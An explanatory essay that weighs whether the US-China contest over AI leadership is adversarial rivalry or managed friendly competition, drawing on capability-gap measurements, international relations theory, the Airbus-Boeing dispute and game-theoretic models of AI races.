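# Is the competition between states over AI leadership adversarial rivalry or managed friendly competition?

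## The competition over AI leadership and the words used for it

States compete to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Leading can mean having the most capable models, the large computer programs that write text and code and now carry out long tasks on their own. It can also mean having the chips and electric power to run those models, or making more use of them across the economy and the military. A country can be first in one of these and second in another, which was roughly the situation at the end of 2026.

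People agree much less on what kind of competition this is. Some describe a contest between adversaries that one side has to win, while others describe a rivalry that rules and regular contact can keep within limits. President Donald Trump has at times described his relationship with China's leader, Xi Jinping, as a friendship.

### Who competes

Governments set the rules and fund some of the work, but private companies build most AI systems. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading firms in the United States (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making models. In China, dozens of companies make them. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026. Gul argues that China would therefore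 stay near the front even if one or two companies made serious mistakes. These firms also compete with each other as hard as they compete with American firms, so it is imprecise to write about "China" as a single competitor.

No other country has a comparable group of model builders, but several have something both leaders want. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, South Korea produces much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. The Gulf states offer money and energy for data centres. Britain has Google DeepMind and a respected government testing institute. The European Union has a large market, a detailed AI law and one well-known developer, France's Mistral. India has engineers and a vast number of users.

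*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024) reviews the literature on that phrase and finds that most of it concerns only the United States and China, with some writers adding Russia or the European Union. Critics object that this reduces a world of many powers to two camps. The two-country picture is about right for the best AI models but clearly wrong for chips.

### The gap between the best models

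CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published one of the better-documented measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested until then, and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

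The method comes from school testing. CAISI treated each model as a student and each test task as an exam question, then fitted an ability θ to every model and a difficulty δ to every task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model facing a task exactly at its own level succeeds half the time. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1260 and V4 at 800. In practice, on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

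According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matches models only two months old. Most of the disagreement with CAISI's results comes from the choice of tests. On contest mathematics, V4 scored 96% or better, about the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private tests should get more weight, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, and CAISI had committed to its list of tests beforehand.

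CAISI is of course an arm of one of the two competitors. It helps that others land in the same region:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capability, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.
- Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, again by Epoch AI's count. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a fair proxy, though not the same comparison.
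- In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers found that model, released in June, about equal to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. That makes six months.
- Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, compared models on narrow hacking tasks and found GLM-5.2 four months behind and V4 five. In 2025 it had found open-weight models six to 10 months behind.

In mid-2026 the gap was between four and eight months, and six is a reasonable single estimate. It had probably narrowed since 2025.

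The response to Kimi K3 shows how easily people misjudge the AI lead. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, and it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, the building of what users see on a web page. The news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never achieved full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Kimi third in its general ranking in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI*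 (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was describing a possible gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Other reports make the gap sound much smaller. Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7% in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. The Stanford figure rests on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The lead there was 39 points, which on this type of scale means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. People comparing two chat answers will also often miss differences that a hard programming task exposes.

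In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) split Chinese capability into what China produces at home and what it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on another's output). If American companies slowed down, the derived part would slow too, so even a good estimate of today's gap in months is a poor guide to how fast China would catch up. That seems right, although nobody has a firm estimate of how large the derived part is.

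### Chips, power and use

No measure as tidy as months behind exists for the other two kinds of leadership.

The United States is ahead in chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced ones, and since 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China, with some exceptions. The United States also leads in private AI investment, which The Next Web (2026) puts at $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding, which matters much more in China, so the true difference is smaller. Chinese companies have also learned to use their resources more efficiently. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts credit efficiency for part of their progress, while US agencies attribute it to copying. Meituan trained its model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips. This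 shows that a Chinese company can train a good model without Nvidia's chips, though one model is not enough to establish that China has a strong chip industry.

China has the advantage in electric power, and according to The Next Web it invests far more in energy infrastructure than the United States does. Because chips need power to run, the American lead in chips and the Chinese lead in power partly offset each other.

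Which country leads in using AI depends on the measure. According to Fortune, China installed more than 295,000 industrial robots in a year and the United States 34,200, but many industrial robots run on fixed programs with little AI. In software, Gul reports that within a year of their debut, the phone maker Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of all traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to many models. Lower prices help attract users, and CAISI found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, and its traffic data omit purchases made directly from OpenAI or Google.

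There is less public evidence on military use of AI, and it is older. Heeks and He cite a 2024 review of articles by Chinese military experts, most of whom saw serious barriers to using AI in their own forces and expected the United States to keep its military lead. China therefore looks stronger in using AI in factories and the United States in military use, but neither judgement is very secure.

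### Arms races and security dilemmas

Two terms from the study of war come up constantly in this debate, and writers often use them loosely.

An arms race is a build-up in which each side adds military capability mainly in response to the other's additions. Two countries that both buy a lot of ships for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. Britain and Germany were in one before the First World War. Britain launched a new type of battleship, the *Dreadnought*, in 1906, and Germany began building ships of the same type. In 1909 the British government, alarmed by the German programme, approved eight more.

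A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other takes similar steps. Suppose a government uses an AI model to find and repair flaws in the software of its own power grid. The same model could find flaws in a neighbour's grid. The neighbour cannot tell which use the government intends, so it builds a similar model, which worries the first government in turn, even though neither wanted a conflict. ABC News reported that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, raised a similar concern in September 2026, when he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that people could use to find and "weaponize" software flaws. Both companies also offer those models as tools for defence.

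A security dilemma can produce an arms race, but an arms race can also start because one side intends to attack, in which case reassurance will not stop it. Much of the AI build-up fits neither term neatly. A company that buys chips to sell office software is responding to customers and commercial rivals, even if the resulting model could also help a navy. Heeks and He therefore distinguish "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war". The second pair presents the relationship as a matter of national security and describes it in military terms.

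### From "strategic competition" to "healthy competition"

Official language has changed considerably. In 2018 the first Trump administration's defence strategy made "strategic competition" between states, rather than terrorism, the main American security concern. The phrase "AI cold war" dates from the same year, when it appeared in the title of a *Wired* article, and Chinese officials have long accused Washington of a "cold war mentality". Under President Biden, officials kept the word "competition" but added that the United States and China should manage it responsibly. The second Trump administration dropped that qualifier and titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*.

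The language softened in 2026. In May the US and Chinese governments adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" for their relationship. At the White House on September 24, Xi called for "healthy" competition and spoke of a shared responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good" (Ruberry, 2026, *Xi calls for 'healthy' competition between China and US*). Trump described his relationship with Xi as a "truly great friendship" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *'Let's race, not wrestle'*). The White House said the leaders had agreed on a new name for AI, "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

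The older vocabulary never went away, though, and the same officials use both.

### The two descriptions

Trump describes the competition in adversarial terms. *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, records him repeating that "whoever wins AI, wins" and insisting that the United States keep its technological edge. The reasoning is that companies, spies and armies use the same models, so a government that lets a rival get ahead commercially cannot expect to stay safe militarily. On this view, helping the other side is foolish and slowing it down is prudent. People who want AI developed more slowly can also favor holding China back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September that called for a slowdown in AI development and urged the US government to keep looking for ways to limit China's. Beijing,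 in turn, accuses the United States of pursuing an AI monopoly.

Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, supports the other description. Sun does not deny the rivalry, but argues that some dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological misuse or a loss of human control over a system, would hurt both countries whoever was ahead, and that "there is still meaningful room for cooperation" on them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said much the same when he named "avoiding shared risks" as the thing to discuss with China. On this view, the two governments can keep competing for customers, chips and prestige while agreeing on how to warn each other when something goes wrong. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, expects such an arrangement to "help the two countries to build technical confidence over time".

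## Defining the two descriptions so that evidence can decide between them

"Managed friendly competition" makes two claims: that rules govern the competition, and that the states wish each other well. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian are asking for rules, while Trump is describing goodwill when he speaks of a great friendship with Xi. People easily offer evidence for one claim as if it supported the other. A hotline between two governments, for example, shows that they have agreed on a way to talk, but not that they wish each other well, since two governments that each fear an attack have even more reason to install one.

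### Rules and goodwill

Competition is managed when rules, channels or agreements limit it and both sides keep them. It is friendly when each side can accept the other's success and does not expect the other to attack or coerce it. The opposite of friendly competition is adversarial rivalry, in which each side sees the other's success as a threat and is willing to harm the other to prevent it. Either kind can be managed or unmanaged, because hostile states can keep rules and friendly states can do without them.

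| | Managed | Unmanaged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | The United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis | North and South Korea in 1950 |
| Benign | The United States and Canada on fishing and trade | Two emerging economies courting the same foreign investors |

The superpowers agreed on some limits after they nearly went to war in 1962, but they still regarded each other as enemies. In 1950 each Korean government claimed to be the only legitimate one, and the North invaded the South. The investor example comes from Poast's *Competitors, Adversaries, or Enemies?* (2020), which adds that competitors need not be hostile.

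Adversarial rivalry covers the whole top row of the table, but managed friendly competition covers only one cell. Establishing managed friendly competition therefore requires showing both that the two sides keep rules and that they mean each other no harm.

Hostile states can have reasons to keep rules. In *Social Theory of International Politics*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (1999) gives three reasons a state might follow a norm: a stronger power forces it to, it gains something by doing so, or it thinks the norm is right. Only the last has much to do with goodwill. In the chapter *Three cultures of anarchy*, Wendt also argues that shared rules are neutral between conflict and cooperation, because a norm can glorify war as well as forbid it.

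### Enemies, rivals and friends

Wendt sorts relationships by the violence each side expects from the other. A state regards another as an enemy when it believes the other denies its right to exist as an independent state and will therefore use violence against it without limit. Rivals expect each other to respect that right, although they may still use force over territory or advantage. Friends settle disputes without war or the threat of war, and they fight together if someone else threatens one of them.

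These definitions are narrower than everyday usage. In Wendt's terms, Britain and Argentina were rivals in the Falklands War of 1982 because neither tried to conquer the other, though people commonly call them enemies.

Wendt's definition of friendship requires states to defend each other against attack, which nobody in the AI debate expects of the United States and China. The relevant standard for friendly competition is closer to a case Wendt mentions in passing, of states that "live in peace but go their separate ways". But Wendt's friendship concerns only security, so friends can still quarrel bitterly about money. Wendt observes that the United States regularly argues with Canada over fish, trade and the environment but does not consider using force to win those arguments, despite having far more military power.

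According to the theory, a state that believes it faces an enemy plans for the worst case, pays most attention to relative strength and is less likely to return a friendly gesture, so a security dilemma can turn two wary governments into real enemies. Hostile acts are therefore good evidence that a relationship is hostile now, but weaker evidence of what either side originally wanted.

### Counting disputes or reading perceptions

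Other scholars have tried to identify rivals in the historical record, and they disagree about what to look for.

Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz identify rivalries by counting militarised disputes, cases in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. They call a rivalry enduring if it has six or more such disputes over at least 20 years. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), they found 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classed 63 as enduring. The great merit of this method is that other people can check the count.

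Poast objects that counting militarised disputes leaves out successful deterrence. Two states in an arms race would not qualify as rivals if each deterred the other from ever acting. The method can also miss conflict over AI, because neither a ban on chip sales nor the theft of a model is a militarised dispute. Two countries could take such steps against each other for a decade without adding to the count.

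William Thompson's alternative is strategic rivalry, which depends on what decision-makers believe. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson write that leaders single out another state as a competitor and an enemy that poses an actual or potential military threat. A strategic rival must be both a competitor and a threat. Israel has felt threatened by activity inside Lebanon without treating the Lebanese state as a competitor. France and Germany have competed for leadership in Europe, but since 1955 neither has regarded the other as a threat, so they are not strategic rivals. Thompson and his colleagues judged what leaders believed by reading diplomatic histories and news reports, and two careful readers could disagree.

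Thompson's approach suits AI better, because leaders can come to see a technology as a threat long before any fighting starts. Strategic rivals were on opposite sides in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816, according to the book's chapter *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008). The share of rivals that went to war is lower. Dreyer's *Perceptions of Rivalry* (2014) reports that 45.7% of 173 pairs of strategic rivals had fought a war, based on the same research.

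Calling the United States and China "rivals" conveys very little until the word is defined, because scholars use it differently. Wendt uses it for a middle category, milder than "enemy", while Thompson defines strategic rivals as enemies. Some of the scholars Dreyer cites call the United States and Canada "issue rivals" because the two have never settled certain maritime claims.

In *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, Antulio Echevarria (2026) of the US Army War College defines rivalry most strictly, as a relationship in which each state seeks to undermine the other's capacity to compete. An ordinary competitor wants a particular outcome, and diplomacy, deterrence or economic pressure can deal with it. Echevarria classes the United States and China as rivals from 1949 to 1972 and again since the Taiwan crisis of 1996, and recommends a mix of containment (pressure that wears a rival down, if possible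 until it collapses) and preclusion (denying it the resources to keep competing).

Classifying China as a rival does not support the recommendation, because it leaves open whether the United States should try to destroy China's capacity to compete. Of the 138 rivalries since 1815 that Echevarria examined, he found that 76 (55%) ended peacefully and without either side losing its capacity to compete. The dates also rest on military history, mainly over Taiwan. That history makes a hostile contest over AI more likely, but showing that one exists requires evidence from the AI contest itself.

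### Two proposals for managing the competition

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, has promoted "managed strategic competition" since 2021. Rudd, in *Short of War*, calls growing tension between the United States and China inevitable and war avoidable. Axios (2022), in *Former Australian PM Kevin Rudd on U.S.-China "managed competition"*, sets out the parts of the proposal:

- Each government makes its red lines clear, meaning the acts it will not tolerate, along with how it would respond to them.
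- They leave room for "non-lethal competition" in ideology, foreign influence and trade.
- They cooperate where both need to, for example on climate and financial stability.

Rudd's proposal depends mainly on its red lines, because a government that knows how the other will respond is less likely to start a war by mistake. The version China Daily published in July 2021 cites the arrangements Washington and Moscow reached after the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that the task should be easier in today's far less trying circumstances. In Foreign Affairs' *Rivals Within Reason?* (2022), Rudd describes the alternative as "a process of push and shove", mainly between the two militaries, in the hope that nobody pushes too far on any given day. He was still arguing for the proposal as ambassador to Washington in September 2024, according to Caixin's *Asia New Vision Forum* (2024).

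Rudd's proposal does not require either government to like or trust the other. Its main mechanism is deterrence, so it belongs in the hostile, managed cell of the table, and it is a mistake to cite Rudd in support of friendly competition.

Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, who both later held senior posts under President Biden, made a related argument from the American side in *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019). They argue that the era of engagement with China is over. Engagement, they say, rested on the mistaken belief that trade and diplomacy would transform China, and they warn that Washington could now repeat the mistake by expecting competition to transform China instead. Without clear ends, they argue, policy would drift toward "competition for competition's sake" and then into a cycle of confrontation. They propose that the United States accept competition as a lasting condition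 and seek favourable terms of coexistence in military, economic and political matters and in global governance.

Unlike Echevarria's containment, which seeks the other side's collapse, this strategy seeks good terms of coexistence, so a government following it can stop once it has them. It also differs from Rudd's proposal because it is a strategy for one country. The United States could follow it fully, and the competition would still be unmanaged if China did not also keep to limits.

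### The foreign-adversary list

"Adversary" also has a legal meaning in the United States, and people often confuse the two uses. Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019, created the category of "foreign adversary". It covers foreign governments and persons whose conduct the Secretary of Commerce judges to have done serious or long-running damage to American security. The Commerce Department's first list, from January 2021, named China (including Hong Kong), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

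Listing lets the department review deals in information and communications technology, and attach conditions to them or block them, if the supplier is under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of someone on the list. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued a rule to keep certain Chinese and Russian software and parts out of internet-connected cars.

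Congress has passed further restrictions that apply to a shorter list of countries: China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. An April 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and a companion law bars data brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to those four countries. These laws do not stop ordinary trade. The limits on selling advanced chips to China come from separate export controls.

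The list is weak evidence about the AI competition because it records one government's view of security in general, formed before today's AI models existed. It also includes Cuba, which is not competing for AI leadership. Official labels are also inconsistent. *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (Echevarria, 2026) notes that the 2025 National Security Strategy identifies China as an economic competitor, while the 2026 National Defense Strategy describes it as a rising economic and military challenger. Both strategies were published while China was legally designated a foreign adversary.

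### Four tests

The definitions above differ in their labels, but they draw on much the same facts and together give four tests. Wendt asks what a state stands to lose and what limits the other side observes. Echevarria's distinction depends on what each side is trying to achieve, and Rudd's on whether there are rules.

| Test | Question | Finding for adversarial rivalry | Finding for managed friendly competition |
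|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | What does a country lose if the other leads? | Its security or independence | Sales, influence, prestige |
| Aims | Does each side want to do well, or want the other to do badly? | It pays a price to set the other back | It pursues its own gains and lets the other prosper |
| Conduct | What do the two sides do to each other? | Threats of force, sabotage, coercion | Subsidies, tariffs, lawsuits, hard bargaining |
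| Rules | Do limits hold when breaking them would pay? | No limits, or limits that fail under strain (unmanaged) | Limits that both sides keep at some cost (managed) |

The tests of stakes, aims and conduct show whether the relationship is hostile or benign, while the rules test shows only whether it is managed. If the first three tests indicated hostility but the rules held, the competition between the United States and China would be hostile but managed, which is the combination Rudd has in mind.

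The stakes that leaders perceive can differ from the real ones. Perceived stakes matter more for predicting behaviour, as Colaresi and colleagues point out about the Soviet Union, which in hindsight was a much weaker competitor than it had seemed. Both matter equally for choosing a policy, because if leaders fear a loss that would never happen, better information could make the relationship less hostile without anyone giving anything up.

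Aims are the hardest to observe, since governments rarely announce that they want to cripple another country. The most useful sign is a government accepting a loss to keep something from another country. For example, a government that bans its own companies from selling a product there gives up revenue, which is hard to explain as ordinary commercial competition. The government may want to hold back the other country's whole economy or only its military, and the scope of the ban helps show which. A ban limited to a few items with clear military uses fits the narrower aim, while one that grows to cover ordinary commercial goods suggests the wider one.

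The conduct test works only if the evidence separates the two descriptions. One way to see this is with odds. If E is some piece of evidence,

odds after seeing E = odds before × P(E | adversarial) / P(E | friendly),

where the odds are those of adversarial rivalry against friendly competition, and P(E | friendly) is the probability of seeing E if the competition is friendly. Take some invented numbers. If 90% of hostile pairs of states have a tariff fight in a given decade, and 60% of friendly pairs do too, then a tariff fight multiplies the odds of hostility by only 1.5. If half of hostile pairs threaten force and one friendly pair in 100 does, a threat of force multiplies them by 50. Nobody has measured these rates for AI. But a long list of trade disputes may still prove less than one credible threat.

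A rule is evidence of restraint only when a government follows it despite an obvious reason to break it. An agreement to do what each side would have done anyway is therefore not evidence of restraint. The phrase "constructive strategic stability", from May 2026, names a relationship and does not by itself prohibit anything.

### Airbus and Boeing

The long dispute between the United States and the European Union over aircraft subsidies is a useful case for checking the tests, because it was fierce even though the two sides were friends by almost any definition.

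In October 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about European government loans to Airbus, and the EU complained about American tax breaks and research money for Boeing. The WTO ruled against both. In October 2019 its arbitrators allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and it chose goods including aircraft, wine, cheese and Scotch whisky. A year later they allowed the EU to impose tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods a year, and it chose aircraft, tractors and spirits. In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years.

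A lot of money and many jobs were at stake, but no European government feared that more Boeing sales would threaten its independence. Most EU members were also military allies of the United States through NATO.

Each side aimed to win orders for its own manufacturer and subsidised it at the other's expense, but neither tried to stop the other from building airliners. Throughout the dispute, a joint venture between America's General Electric and France's Safran supplied engines to both Airbus and Boeing. Either government would have targeted that supply first if it had wanted to cripple the other's aircraft industry.

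The aircraft dispute was rough, and winemakers and whisky distillers who had nothing to do with aircraft lost money. But the parties used only subsidies, lawsuits and tariffs, and none threatened force.

Both sides followed the rules reasonably well. They litigated for about 15 years and waited for the arbitrators' permission before imposing the large tariffs, then stayed within the amounts allowed. They were much worse at obeying the rulings against their own subsidies, so calling the competition "managed" does not mean that it went smoothly.

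The dispute therefore lands in the benign, managed cell. If someone had counted only the tariffs, it would have looked like economic war.

The same tests can also count against a friendship. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Trump refused to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland, a territory of Denmark, which belongs to both NATO and the EU. Friends in Wendt's sense do not threaten war over their disputes, so this refusal is stronger evidence against the friendship than the tariffs on cheese are.

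### Common errors

Tone is poor evidence of whether the competition is adversarial or friendly. Leaders call each other friends because it commits them to nothing, and they talk tough for audiences at home. Ordinary people don't reliably attach dislike to the word "rival". Dreyer surveyed 261 American undergraduates in 2012 and asked them to rate the country they considered America's main rival, which for most was China, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average was 44.6, compared with 33.9 for the main rival of their favourite sports team. Statements deserve more weight when they commit the speaker to something, such as a promise whose breach the other side could see and punish.

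It is also a mistake to judge the whole relationship by one sector. The United States can treat advanced chips as a matter of national security while Americans go on buying Chinese phones. Within AI, too, governments may fight over chips and military uses while leaving companies to compete for customers in the usual way. It is better to apply the tests to each part separately and then ask which parts could spread conflict to the others. A conflict over chips could plausibly spread, since models and military systems both depend on chips.

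A period of cooperation can also be misleading. Colaresi and colleagues found that rivalries typically include such periods. Greece and Turkey have come close to war several times in recent decades while both belonged to NATO, and the two Koreas have discussed reunification between armed incidents. A year with several friendly summits could be the end of a rivalry or a pause in one, and the summits look the same in both cases. The states' behavior in their next serious dispute is better evidence.

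Some accounts look at only one side. Wendt describes how, when one government expects limits and the other observes none, the relationship can quickly become one between enemies, whatever the more restrained side intended. Hitler's response to the Munich agreement of 1938 is the likely example. The tests therefore have to cover Washington and Beijing separately, and a benign result for only one is not enough.

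Finally, a company's actions are evidence about a state only if the government ordered them, paid for them, or knew about them and chose to let them continue. Without that link, a Chinese developer training a model on an American model's output, or an American executive calling for tighter limits on China, is evidence only about the company.

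## Working out what winning and losing are worth

How far a government will go to stay ahead depends on what it expects to lose by falling behind. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that link exact. A theorist writes down what each outcome is worth to each side (the payoff) and works out what a sensible player would do. Nobody has measured the payoffs for AI, so the results cannot predict what the United States and China will do, but they can show which beliefs lead to a race.

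### Two games

Suppose two governments are each building a powerful AI system. Each can either take care, which means testing the system fully before relying on it, or race. The table gives one government's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other's payoffs are symmetric.

| | The other takes care | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

The better choice depends on a government's payoff from racing while the other takes care. Suppose first that this payoff is 3. Beating a careful rival is then worth something, but less than a safe outcome for both, perhaps because a rushed system might fail. If the other government takes care with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p from taking care and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Taking care is therefore at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3.

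Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, called Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone: both take care, or both race. Two governments that would each prefer care can still race because each is only 60% sure that the other will take care. This is an example of the security dilemma, and it means that a race does not prove ill will.

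If a government that races alone gets 5 instead, the expected payoff from racing is 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from being careful, whatever p is. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't solve it, because a government certain that its rival will be careful still does better by racing. Only a change in the payoffs helps. A penalty of more than 1 for racing while the rival is careful would turn the game back into a stag hunt.

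The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) describes the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will" as having the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, but the argument fits a stag hunt just as well. "They will build it" is a claim about p, and a government that believes this claim should race in either game. Evidence that the other side is holding back is a reason to stop in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

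One government with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to start a race. If Washington would get 5 from racing alone and Beijing would get 3, Washington races whatever Beijing does, and Beijing races too because it sees that Washington will.

### How enmity lowers safety

Governments and companies choose how careful to be, not just whether to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, with several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

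- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
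- If another team wins and its AI works, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity.

Enmity runs from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two states and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can still win, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. The follower is indifferent between the two when

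s − Δ = (1 − e)s.

Subtracting s from both sides gives Δ = es, so s = Δ/e. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it, and any less care would add risk that the leader doesn't need to take to win. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2, enmity makes an enormous difference:

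| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The same state wins in every row. At full enmity, the AI it wins with causes a disaster four times out of five, so its victory is worth a fifth of what it would be worth at an enmity of 0.2.

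The model gives both sides the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader's enmity doesn't affect the result, because the leader wants to win in any case and takes only as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. If the United States leads in this model, China's fear of an American success limits how much care the United States takes. Even an American government that bore China no ill will would cut corners on safety if China feared its success enough.

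In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that enmity can be high either because the states are already rivals or because the technology would give its owner a great deal of power. Beating even a bitter rival to a new fighter jet is not worth much corner-cutting, but beating one to the atomic bomb was. The United States went ahead with its first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb's builders had feared that Germany would build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that Washington would have accepted less risk if its competitor had been Britain.

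More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when e = 1, µ = 2 and every team knows every other team's capability, that chance is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

### When more information is dangerous

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* concerns what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each knows only its own; and each knows everyone's. For two teams their formulas give these chances of disaster:

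| Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team in that position has an even chance of already being ahead, in which case cutting corners would only make a win it would have had anyway less safe. When teams know their own capability, the weak ones take more risks. When they also know each other's, close races become dangerous, because two teams that can see they are level both cut safety. Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on µ, which measures how much skill counts compared with taking risks.

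Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one state's score is ahead by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is what they call decisiveness. With d = 0.2, the state ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the smaller of 1 and Δ/e comes back as the leader's safety.

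Whether open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy depends on how much luck affects the race. When decisiveness is low, luck matters more and cutting a few corners gains a state very little, so both states stay careful. Open knowledge is then safer, because a laggard that is far behind can see that racing is pointless. It is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

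It is hard to say how high decisiveness is in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, as each new AI model largely is. But an unexpected improvement in method can benefit a team with fewer chips. Published measurements such as CAISI's move the competition toward the open case, which should calm it if the gap is wide and intensify it if the gap is closing.

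Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving it. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 was public proof that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite project. These cases don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit its categories. Missiles are also a poor match for a race with a single winner, since both countries went on to build hundreds of them.

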